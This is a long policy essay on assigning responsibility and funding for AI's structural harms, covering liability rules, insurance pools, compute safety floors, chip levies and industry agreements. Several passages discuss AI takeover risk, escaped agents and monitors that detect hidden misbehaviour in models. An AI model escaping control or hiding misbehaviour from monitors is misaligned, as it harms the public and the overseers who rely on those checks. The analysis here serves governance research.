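Companies can resist paying for structural harm partly because each can plausibly say the harm would have happened without it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty inside governments, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

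Thompson (2014) points out in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that the harm from a disaster like an oil spill can exceed what the people involved could reasonably answer for, even added together. But blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, however much each contributed. Thompson still sees a role for individual responsibility, because the failure can be described more narrowly. Somebody may have skipped a standard safety check, for example, even if nobody caused all the damage. Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that it is premature to treat the difficulty of assigning individual responsibility as one of principle, since much depends on what counts as a cause.

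### Thousands of firms and one outcome

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. Moore (2001), in *Causation in the law*, notes that this test is problematic when the causes present were more than enough to produce the harm.

Suppose thousands of firms replace 8 million workers with AI, and everyone else's wages fall by a total of $80 billion a year because more people are competing for fewer jobs. If each replacement lowers wages a little, then each firm is a but-for cause of part of the loss, since wages would have been higher without its replacements. A bakery that replaced one worker lowered other workers' wages by a total of $10,000 a year. But that loss is spread over 100 million people, so each loses a hundredth of a cent a year, and nobody will sue over that.

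Workers' political influence may disappear more abruptly. Suppose a general strike can force a government to negotiate until firms have replaced 6 million workers, after which the economy can run without the strikers. Suppose also that firms have replaced 8 million. If a bakery that replaced one worker had kept that worker, the total would have been 7,999,999 and the strike would still have failed. The strike would also have failed if a retailer that replaced 200,000 workers had kept them all. Under the but-for test, no single firm caused the loss of influence, although together they plainly did.

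This will happen often with structural harm, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe define it by how little any one agent's behaviour changes the risk.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed an alternative in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, an act is a cause if some set of things that actually happened was enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without that act. The bakery's one replacement and 5,999,999 others are just enough to defeat the strike, and without the bakery's they fall one short. The bakery is therefore a cause, and so is every other firm that replaced someone.

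The NESS test removes the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway, but it doesn't determine how much each firm owes. Dividing responsibility by the number of jobs each firm cut would give the retailer 2.5 percent and the bakery one part in 8 million. Causing harm also doesn't by itself make a firm legally liable for it. Replacing a worker with software is generally lawful, so a court could find that thousands of firms caused the harm but none acted wrongfully. The software's developer, the company that made the chips it runs on, and a government that taxed wages more heavily than machines may also be causes.

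### Four reasons to owe something

An actor might have a duty because it contributed to the harm, benefited from it, is able to help, or holds a role that carries the duty.

| | Contribution | Benefit | Capacity to help | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Supply the developers | Profits from chip sales | Can track chips and refuse some buyers | Few duties beyond export law |
| Frontier developers | Build the models | Revenue and higher share prices | Can test, restrict or delay a model | Legal duties and their own safety promises |
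| Deployers | Decide to replace workers | Lower wage bills | Little when acting alone | Duties to their staff |
| States | Set taxes and buy AI systems | Growth and military power | Can tax, legislate and negotiate | Protecting their residents |

In the wage example, responsibility based on contribution falls first on the deployers, since they chose to replace people. Responsibility based on benefit may fall on others, because competition could force the bakery to pass its savings on to customers, while a chip maker with few rivals keeps large profits. States have the most capacity, because they can tax the winners and support the losers, and protecting residents is also their job. If a developer caused the harm by rushing out an unsafe model, responsibility based on contribution would fall on the developer instead.

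How much each actor contributed to the harm is usually the best basis for assigning compensation, because actors who pay for the harm they cause have a reason to cause less. Capacity to prevent harm matters more when assigning duties of prevention, but relying on it alone would discourage developers from building that capacity. A developer that built a good safety team would take on more duties, while a rival could avoid them by staying ignorant.

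In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that duties can be assigned without first finding someone to blame. People who take part in the processes behind an injustice share a responsibility to change them, even if they have followed every rule. What each should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act with others. The bakery might owe no damages but still have a duty to support better protection for displaced workers. Victims share the responsibility too, partly because they have the most interest in change.

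Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to the book that people who neglect such a duty for years surely deserve some blame. Thompson's proposal helps by having investigators separate individual mistakes from faults in an organisation's design, then name particular people to monitor the design and correct it. A government could make one official responsible for tracking how much public institutions still depend on human workers. People could then blame that official for failing to report the spread of AI, though not for the spread itself.

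### Shared benefits and unequal duties

Climate law assigns responsibility based on both a country's contribution to the problem and its capacity to address it. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities". Blomquist and colleagues trace the principle to developing countries' fear that emissions limits would hold back their industries. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for a fixed list of mostly rich countries. China had no target, and within about a decade it was the world's largest emitter. A fixed list of AI powers could go out of date even faster. Duties that begin at a certain level of revenue or computing power would apply to new leaders as they emerge.

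The principle also helps answer an objection to calling AI safety a global public good. At present, people can reasonably tell the leading developers and states that safety is their job. Blomquist and colleagues worry that the label weakens this demand, because a duty that belongs to everyone is easy for each party to neglect. A developer could also use the label to excuse delaying its own testing until there is a treaty.

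But whether something is a public good depends on who can enjoy it, which doesn't settle who should pay. A factory that pollutes a town's air has to fit the filter, even though everyone in the town benefits. If 8 billion people split the cost of a $1 billion safety programme equally, a subsistence farmer and the head of an AI company would each pay 12.5 cents, which none of the four bases supports. The worry about excuses is still a good reason to give named actors specific duties. For example, a developer can test its own model without waiting for other countries to agree.

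### Suing an industry

Courts have sometimes made defendants pay without knowing which of them caused an injury. In 1948 the Supreme Court of California heard a case in which two hunters had carelessly fired in the same direction and one of them had hit a man in the eye. The court held both liable for the entire loss unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his. Under joint liability, the victim can collect everything from either defendant, which helps if one of them has no money.

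In 1972, a federal court in New York extended the idea to six companies that made nearly all of America's blasting caps. Thirteen children had been injured by caps whose makers they couldn't identify. The companies had followed a common safety standard and left some safety work to their trade association, so the court reasoned that they might have controlled the risk jointly. It warned that a rule suited to five or ten producers could be unreasonable for an industry of countless small ones.

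Frontier AI looks rather like the blasting-cap industry because it has few producers and a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum. But applying the same reasoning to AI could backfire, because developers might choose not to help write a shared safety standard if doing so made them liable for their rivals' accidents.

The Supreme Court of California dealt with a much larger industry in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell had developed a tumour after her mother took DES, a drug sold to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made it, and she could not find out whose version her mother had taken. The court ruled four to three that she could sue if her defendants together held a substantial share of the market. Each defendant would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the drug that injured her.

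Dividing damages by market share can be fair over many cases. Suppose a drug causes 1,000 women $1 million of harm each, and one company made a fifth of the supply. It pays $200,000 in each case, or $200 million in total, which is about equal to the harm its own pills did. The dissenting judges objected that in any single case, a company might pay even though it probably did not cause the injury.

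Market-share liability could work for some AI accidents. If several companies' agents were loose on the internet and one shut down a hospital without leaving a trace, the victims, like Sindell, could not prove whose product had harmed them. But every company made DES to the same formula, whereas AI models differ in how safe they are. Suppose five developers with equal market shares each cause $2 billion of harm a year, and each pays a fifth of the total. If one halves the harm it causes, the total falls to $9 billion and its bill falls from $2 billion to $1.8 billion, so it saves only a fifth of the $1 billion of harm it prevented.

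The rule would not help with the failed strike either. Sindell could not tell which company had injured her. In the strike, everyone knows which firms replaced workers, but those firms acted lawfully and caused the damage together.

### Dividing a $10 billion loss

The choice of what to measure can matter as much as the legal rule. Suppose four developers have to share a $10 billion loss.

| Developer | Share of revenue | Share of compute | Bill by revenue | Bill by compute |
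|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a large seller | 60% | 30% | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| B, a smaller seller | 30% | 20% | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| C, which uses most of its chips for internal research | 9% | 40% | $0.9 billion | $4 billion |
| D, which gives its models away | 1% | 10% | $0.1 billion | $1 billion |

Revenue is a reasonable measure of benefit, and perhaps of contribution if the harm came from products that customers paid for, but it misses most of what C and D do. Compute captures C's internal research, but it also includes chips used for safety work, so C would owe more if it bought extra chips to test its models. Under either measure, being careful doesn't reduce what a developer owes.

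If D earned only $1 billion a year, a bill based on compute would take a full year's revenue. If D went bankrupt and paid nothing, victims would receive only $9 billion if each developer owed just its own share. Under joint liability, the other three would cover the missing $1 billion. If they divided it by compute, A would pay about $3.3 billion in total, B $2.2 billion and C $4.4 billion.

### The nuclear industry's pool

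Since Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act in 1975, American nuclear operators have been committed in advance to sharing the cost of a major accident. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must pay a retrospective premium of up to roughly $160 million for each reactor it owns. Together, the two layers provide about $16 billion.

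A pool like this gives competitors a reason to watch each other. If five AI developers shared a $10 billion loss equally, a measure that cut one developer's chance of causing it by 1 percentage point would save the group $100 million on average. That developer would save only $20 million, which weakens its own reason to be careful. The other four would save $80 million between them, so they could afford to inspect it and insist on the measure.

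In practice, retrospective premiums did not make nuclear operators do this. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the operators formed a mutual insurer (one owned by its policyholders) and regulated themselves effectively only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By then they had seen how one company's accident could damage them all, and they began paying premiums in advance.

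### Compulsory insurance for frontier AI

Trout wants AI developers to buy insurance before their first disaster. Insurance creates moral hazard, because insured people have less reason to be careful. It reduces harm only if the insurer more than makes up for this by inspecting its customers, charging riskier ones more and refusing those that ignore basic precautions. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks this could happen under a narrow legal requirement to buy insurance but not under a broad one.

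| | Requirement Trout expects to achieve little | Requirement Trout recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| What it covers | Many harms, including small accidents | Specific catastrophes |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Can a company insure itself through a subsidiary? | Yes | No |

An insurer that could lose $2 billion at once has to study the danger beforehand, whereas with small policies it can wait for accidents and then adjust its prices. The ban on insuring through a subsidiary matters because a subsidiary is unlikely to challenge its parent company.

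Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects few to willingly offer much more than $500 million of cover. The government would therefore encourage developers to create a mutual and threaten that, if they didn't, it would make insurers form a joint association that charged higher premiums. If premiums were 10 percent of the cover, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford.

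The mutual is modeled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects plants and shares good practice, and the insurer uses the inspections to set premiums. Members also put pressure on one another. The institute once forced out a plant owner's chief executive by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. An AI mutual could do similar work and pay for safety research that no member would fund alone.

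There are good reasons to expect less from an AI mutual. Most nuclear operators at the time sold electricity in separate regional markets, so they could open their plants to each other without losing customers, whereas AI developers would be showing their methods to direct rivals. The nuclear institute also had the backing of a regulator that could revoke a plant's licence, and Trout accepts that this threat was important. Finally, five developers are too few to spread risk well, especially if their models share a flaw.

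If developers are liable only for negligence, courts will tend to judge them by what the rest of the industry does. A single insurer covering all developers could then save money by keeping industry standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

Even a well-designed scheme would cover only part of a very large disaster. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, a tenth of the cost of a $200 billion cyberattack. The largest developers could pay $20 billion themselves, so the case for insurance depends less on compensation than on making companies take rare dangers seriously.

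Pricing the risk would also be hard. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell which developers are safer. Trout replies that insurers could at least charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale, and require specific precautions. This would discourage reckless expansion but do less to reward careful engineering. Insurers also have a poor record with dangers they haven't imagined, and were unprepared for both the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

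### Harms without a price

A court needs a claimant with a measurable loss and a defendant who is legally responsible for it. An insurer needs a defined event and some way to calculate the payment. Some structural harms therefore have no price that either could set:

- people's loss of political influence as governments and employers come to need them less;
- lower wages across an economy after thousands of lawful business decisions;
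- a higher risk of war because AI makes nuclear forces look vulnerable;
- thinner safety margins across the industry before any accident has happened;
- human extinction, which would leave nobody to make a claim.

Economists might estimate the lost wages, but workers would still have no one to sue. Trout gives the similar example of local newsrooms that closed as advertising moved online and social media changed what people read. Many companies contributed, and it is unclear what legal wrong any of them committed. Liability and insurance can make developers pay for some of the disasters that a race produces, such as an escaped agent that shuts down a power grid. Money to reduce the slower harms has to come from taxes, or from levies that don't depend on proving fault.

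## Spending floors and levies on computing power

A government can make developers pay for remedies without proving that any of them caused harm. A spending floor requires each developer to devote a minimum share of its budget or compute to safety. A compute levy is a charge on AI chips or their use, and the revenue can fund safety work by others. A developer subject to a floor chooses the research itself and will favour whatever helps its products. A public body can use levy revenue to fund research that no company could sell, but it would need access to developers' unreleased models to experiment on them.

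Spending floors and levies can both overcome free riding. In the original game with five developers, a law that made all five pay would leave each $2 billion better off, and none would fall behind a rival that kept its money.

### Early pledges

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They repeated the figure in *Science* in 2024. But "ethical use" is broad enough that a company could count a good deal of ordinary product work towards it.

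OpenAI made a narrower pledge in July 2023, promising 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. It set up a "Superalignment" team to lead the work. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

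In a letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI said that it was still keeping the commitment and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. OpenAI had said in its original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, but it had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence. The letter referred to AI safety in general, which would make the commitment much easier to meet. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had met either version because it published neither its total compute nor the amount it had used for safety.

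### The 25 percent proposals

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) proposes legal minimums for how developers use their compute. Once AI can fully automate software engineering, at least 70 percent would have to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent would have to go to safety research whose results the company publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to non-profit researchers, so the minimum is partly a levy collected in compute. The group suggests piloting a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent immediately.

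*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post from November, asks for the same share without the other limits. ECI is an index of model capability on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where safety often makes up 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs at the low end. The comparison is useful evidence that an industry can survive such a burden, but a weak guide to the right share for AI. Nuclear safety spending pays for containment buildings and cooling systems that engineers know how to build, whereas much of AI safety compute would go to looking for methods that may not exist.

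Any such rule needs someone to check the figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every limit on AI development short of switching off the chips depends on audited reports of how companies use them. A company could obey a rule on the computers that auditors watch and break it on the others. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how the reports could work:

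1. The company logs every job it runs, with the chips, time, user and data involved.
2. AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and estimate how much compute sat idle.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability work.
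4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Under the proposal, companies would first include the reports in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in their financial disclosures, where a false statement carries real liability. A sample report shows how a company might move compute away from capability research. Its percentages are illustrative.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
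|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

This caps capability research but sets no minimum for safety, so a company could comply by selling more of its service. They roughly estimate in the blog version of the proposal that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

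### Relabelled research

A developer can meet a spending floor by relabeling existing work instead of doing new safety research. If it already spends 4 percent of its compute on safety and 8 percent on making its products reliable, it can meet a 10 percent floor by classifying most of the reliability work as safety.

To discourage companies from passing off other research as safety work, the AI Futures Project would make them publish the results and most of the code. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and gives its owner an advantage worth $30 million if the results stay secret, but only $5 million if rivals can read them. The company would have no reason to run it on compute whose output it must publish. Auditors would then mainly have to check that the work had been published, which is easier than judging whether it was really about safety.

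However, a company may keep its newest code out of experiments that it has to publish, which makes the research less relevant to the models people use. The group would therefore allow some exceptions. It would start the minimum at around 5 percent, a share small enough to do little damage if companies spent all of it on capability. If the rule produced safety results without much capability progress, the government would raise the minimum.

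Under a cap, companies are tempted to call capability research something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capability research. They note that counting everything an AI company does would be the hardest definition to evade, but it would also stop companies from using the rest of their compute for safety. Dean and Larsen believe that strong auditing could keep errors to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company could spend nothing on safety and still appear to meet a 5 percent floor, but not a 25 percent one.

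### Who gives up the compute

More compute for safety has to come from either customers or capability research. Gan's model of a single developer compares the two sources. Its 18 months run from the point at which AI can automate software engineering to the point at which it outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. If *x*, *s* and *i* are the shares of compute for capability research, safety research and customers, then

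x + s + i = 1.

At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The danger in any month is

λ = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Here *h* is the danger from having a model of a given capability in use, *k* is the danger from each further step in capability, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both. Each month adds

0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)]

to *S*. The first half is the learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use, so raising *s* from 5 to 25 percent speeds up learning by only 62 percent. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where *H* is the danger added up over the whole period.

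The first three rows below are Gan's results. The last two come from putting a 25 percent floor into the same equations.

| Rule | Research / safety / customers | Chance of catastrophe | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50 / 5 / 45 | 75% | None |
| Fixed safety share, paid for by customers | 50 / 15 / 35 | 58% | None |
| Changing safety share, paid for by customers | 50 / over 33 at first, later 5 / the rest | 51% | None |
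| 25 percent floor, paid for by customers | 50 / 25 / 25 | 46% | None |
| 25 percent floor, paid for by capability research | 30 / 25 / 45 | 36% | 3 months |

The second and third rules take the same amount of service from customers, but the third saves more lives because it does the safety work early. Knowledge gained in the first months protects against all later danger, and customers lose less while the models are weaker. By the time capability is halfway to its endpoint, safety's share is back at 5 percent. ptd's floor would instead rise with capability. A government still learning to audit has good reasons to start with a low floor, but in Gan's model it would miss the months when safety research is worth most.

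Taking compute from capability research reduces the danger more than taking it from customer service, because it also gives researchers extra time before each new capability arrives. But it delays the end of that research, when its chips could start serving customers. Gan chooses between the two sources based on the share of all compute that customers could use after the research ends. If that share is above 63.5 percent, the delay hurts customers so much that they do better to give up some service now. If it is lower, some of the compute should come from capability research.

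The threshold applies to the fixed 15 percent rule and depends heavily on the assumptions. If extra service quickly loses its value to customers, the threshold rises to 240 percent, so research should always contribute. If the value falls slowly, the threshold drops to 43 percent. Research should also contribute if it already takes more than 64 percent of a developer's compute. Anthropic appears to have been above that share in the first half of 2026, although its accounts don't separate research from free users and internal use.

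The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends even more on how well safety research works. The AI Futures Project, the source of the 75 percent, also guessed that careful regulation could cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve the same cut, and calculated how productive safety research must be for that to happen. No experiment supports that figure. Gan also assumed that the danger ends after 18 months. In a variant of the model where it continues, a fixed rule with the same cost to customers leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent.

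A 25 percent floor by itself would leave plenty of room for error before China could take the lead. It would delay American developers by three months, and the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if they stopped completely. The project's full package would leave very little room, because in Gan's equations it would delay them by about ten months if the published safety research advanced capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

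### What a levy would raise

Suppose companies buy $400 billion of AI chips a year and the government adds a charge of 2 percent of the current price. If nobody changed their behaviour, it would raise $8 billion. In practice buyers would order somewhat fewer chips, and chip makers would absorb part of the charge:

buyers' share = supply response ÷ (supply response + demand response).

If a 1 percent change in price changes the number of chips supplied by 3 percent and the number demanded by 1 percent, buyers bear three quarters of the levy. They pay 1.5 percent more per chip, chip makers receive 0.5 percent less, and sales fall by 1.5 percent. The levy then raises about $7.9 billion, $5.9 billion of it from buyers and $2 billion from chip makers. Buyers will pass some of their share on to their customers. When chip factories are running at full capacity, supply hardly responds to price, so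 chip makers bear most of the levy.

That $7.9 billion is almost 200 times what Open Philanthropy offered in its 2025 call for safety proposals. Charles Jones told Gilson that a tax on graphics processors, the chips used for most AI, could fund safety research. Raising Jones's minimum of $310 billion a year from the same chips would require a tax rate of almost 80 percent, even if sales did not fall. A levy could transform the small field of safety research, but spending on Jones's scale would need general taxation.

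The tax base also determines which activities go untaxed. A tax on chips covers internal research and free models, which a tax on revenue misses. A tax on tokens, the fragments of text that models process and generate, covers customer use but can miss training.

### Correcting harm or raising money

A corrective tax of the kind Pigou proposed is meant to reduce a harmful activity, whereas an ordinary revenue tax is meant to raise money while changing behaviour as little as possible.

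Suppose an hour of chip time causes $0.50 of expected harm when a developer uses it for capability research and $0.05 when it serves a customer. If the developer uses 600 million hours for research and 400 million for customers, a corrective tax equal to the expected harm would raise $320 million, as would a flat levy of $0.32 an hour. But moving an hour from research to customers would reduce the developer's bill by $0.45 under the corrective tax and by nothing under the flat levy.

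If the developer responds by moving 200 million hours, the corrective tax raises only $230 million. The harm falls by $90 million, as intended, but a safety institute that relied on the tax would lose more than a quarter of its budget. A fund with permanent staff needs a stable tax base.

Nobody knows how much harm an hour of capability research does, so a levy on computing power couldn't be set to match that harm and in practice would mostly raise revenue. A 2 percent charge might slow development slightly, but it won't stop a race. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers have jumped to "which tax?" before settling more basic questions, including what they want a tax to do.

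A tax's design should depend on its purpose. Brookings' *Future tax policy* advises governments to distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use as productive capital. This makes sense for raising revenue, because a tax on a hospital's research tools also taxes the medicines they help produce. It is less persuasive for a corrective tax, which has to fall on the harmful activity even if that activity is productive.

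In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) describe three possible purposes for taxes: correcting harm, redistributing gains and costs, and paying for oversight. They also see practical advantages. Companies already know how to file taxes, governments already audit them, and Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes in the Senate.

### Where the proposed taxes would send the money

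*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from Vanderbilt University, lists ten taxes on data centres, ten on AI companies and their products, and 14 on chips, data, automation and general income or wealth. It points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, which is one reason to tax revenue or compute instead. The paper's summary does not include safety research among the aims of these taxes, which are to raise revenue, make companies pay a fair share, charge data centres for their effects on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check power.

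Members of Congress have similar priorities. The table draws on *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) and on Faivre and Cen.

| Sponsor | What the government would tax | Where the money would go |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Casar and colleagues | Tokens or AI revenue | Jobs in construction, infrastructure and care |
| Ron Wyden | Data centres | Partly to displaced workers |
| Elizabeth Warren | AI companies, partly by energy use | Workers |
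| Bernie Sanders | A one-time 50 percent tax on three AI companies | A public fund that owns shares for Americans |
| Mark Kelly | Contributions from technology companies | Workers, infrastructure and the environment |

None of these stated uses is safety research. The Sanders bill comes closest to allowing it, because the fund could also distribute money however Congress decides, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Helping displaced workers is a remedy for structural harm, since it improves society's capacity to adapt. But no comparable group of voters is asking for a share to go to research on preventing a catastrophe.

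Casar's bill would charge a company 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever was more, and the rates would rise with unemployment. A company with $50 billion in AI revenue and tokens worth $40 billion would owe $1.5 billion, which is 3 percent of its revenue. The token charge closes a loophole that a tax on revenue alone would leave. It would apply when the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the revenue, as they might be if the company gave much of its service away.

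### The oil importers' fund

Oil importers have paid an international levy since the late 1970s to help compensate victims of oil spills. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, governments agreed that the shipowner and its insurer would pay first, up to a limit, and that an international fund, financed by the levy, would cover claims beyond that. Together these two layers now provide nearly $300 million for a spill, or about $1 billion in countries that have joined a supplementary fund.

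Anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in a year has to contribute to the fund in proportion to the amount. If the fund needed £30 million and contributors had received 1.5 billion tonnes, the levy would be 2 pence a tonne, and a refinery that received 10 million tonnes would pay £200,000.

The levy is hard to avoid because it applies where the oil is delivered. A shipowner can register a tanker in Panama, but a refinery in Rotterdam still has to report the oil it receives. An AI levy could similarly apply to chips where data centres install them, or to AI services where customers use them.

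The fund is a weaker guide to how a government should spend the money. It compensates claimants for oiled beaches and lost fishing income, which they can document, whereas someone running an AI safety fund would have to guess which research might prevent a harm that has not happened. The oil levy also doesn't reward importers for hiring safer tankers, because they pay the same rate per tonne whichever tanker they use.

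### Money without results

A spending floor or a levy can raise money without producing new knowledge. American nuclear utilities began paying a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour in 1983 towards a permanent store for their waste. When the government stopped collecting the fee in 2014, after losing in court, the fund held more than $30 billion. The country still has no such store, because the money did not settle the political fight over where to put one.

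A safety fund could protect itself by releasing money in stages and paying prizes for results, such as a monitoring method that catches hidden misbehaviour in models the inventor has never seen. This works for testable methods but is much less suitable for research on people's political influence, where even a good study may produce nothing a judge could score.

A shortage of qualified researchers may also limit what the money achieves. If a levy doubled spending on safety research but the number of qualified researchers grew by only 20 percent, spending per researcher would rise by two thirds. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that a significant part of American government spending on research went into higher wages for scientists, and that ordinary estimates of its effectiveness might therefore be 30 to 50 percent too high. A fund could start small, pay for training, and give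 researchers compute as well as salaries. The shortage should matter less as AI does more of the research, although people still have to judge whether its results are right.

### Leaving the country and giving less

Developers could move their training runs abroad to avoid a levy, but they can't move their customers. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore favours a tax on tokens that applies where people use them rather than where a company hosts the model. This would also give poorer countries some revenue from foreign AI companies.

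An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubts that tax authorities could identify a single token. This is a serious problem for a tax on the number of tokens, because a company could halve its tax bill by making each token cover twice as much text. A tax on the value of tokens, like Casar's, would prevent this, but someone would have to value the tokens that the company gives away.

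Compulsory payments might also replace voluntary ones. In an experiment that James Andreoni published in 1993, each extra dollar players had to pay towards a public good reduced their voluntary contributions by about 71 cents. This effect matters little for a large levy, because people cannot withdraw more than they were already giving. If donors gave $200 million a year and stopped, a levy raising $7.9 billion would still increase total funding by $7.7 billion.

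The danger is greater for a floor, because a minimum can become the normal amount. A developer that would have spent 30 percent on safety may settle for 25 once the law requires only 25. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found a similar effect in a study of Israeli day-care centres published in 2000. When the centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. Publishing the share each developer actually spends on safety would at least let recruits and customers favour those that exceed the minimum.

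### Who controls the fund

Companies that pay a levy will want to influence how the money is spent. They could press for research that improves their products, or steer funding away from questions that might lead to regulation. American tobacco companies did this for more than 40 years through their own research council, which funded plenty of respectable science while the companies denied that anyone had proved smoking caused disease.

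The Health Effects Institute is a better model. Since 1980 it has studied the harm from vehicle emissions with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, but neither funder chooses its projects. Industry groups had attacked two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that broadly confirmed their findings, and it was hard to dismiss because both sides had paid for it.

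An AI safety fund could work in much the same way. The law would set the levy and send the revenue to several independent grant-makers, so that neither Congress nor the companies could cut off an inconvenient project by threatening the annual budget. Experts who own no shares in AI companies and haven't recently worked for them would choose the research. That rule would exclude many of the people who know the technology best, so the grant-makers would probably need to consult them without giving them a vote.

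Independence would still be of little use to researchers if they couldn't study the most capable models, and a company could refuse access to critics even while its levy paid their salaries. A law creating the fund would therefore have to give its researchers a right to test those models, while protecting trade secrets.

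## Agreements among AI companies

A spending floor or a levy requires legislation, but frontier developers could agree among themselves to be careful. There are only a few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and several of their leaders think the race is going too fast. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that groups in similar positions sometimes govern themselves well. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that had kept shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems going, some for centuries, with others that had failed.

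One success was the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Anyone could count the cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money. This solved the problem of second-order free riding, because the official gained personally from enforcing the rule.

### Ostrom's conditions

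Ostrom identified eight conditions that lasting arrangements tended to share. The table leaves out one that applies to systems with several layers of organisation.

| Condition | The AI industry in late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | The leading American developers know who they are, but Chinese rivals are outside their agreements | Partly |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | A chip maker and several model developers have made the same promises | Weakly |
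| Members can help change the rules | Companies can, but the public cannot | Partly |
| Monitoring | Outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic | Partly |
| Graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences | No agreed penalties | No |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Regular meetings, but no arbitrator | Weakly |
| Government lets the group organise | The White House encourages meetings, but antitrust officials are wary | Partly |

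The lack of sanctions is the most serious gap, and it is hard to fill. Developers could, for example, suspend an offender from a scheme for sharing information about security flaws, but that would make the offender's models less safe for everyone. A deeper difference from Törbel is that much of the harm from careless AI development falls on people outside the industry, whereas villagers who overgrazed the pasture left their own cows hungry.

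### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that is afraid to be careful alone can make a conditional commitment to be careful if its rivals are. An assurance contract makes such commitments binding only once enough parties have signed.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer earned $1.4 billion if both were careful and nothing if both were careless. If only one was careful, it lost $0.3 billion and its rival gained $1.7 billion. Suppose a contract requires both to be careful, but only if both sign.

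| | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer signs** | $1.4 billion | $0 |
| **Developer refuses** | $0 | $0 |

Signing can't leave a developer worse off, and it brings $1.4 billion if the rival signs too. The contract turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, and an easier one than the stag hunt, where trying to cooperate alone left a developer worse off. With two developers, the threat to cancel is also believable, because neither wants to be careful alone. In the earlier example with a trustee and five developers, four would have wanted to go ahead without the fifth, so each had a reason to hold out.

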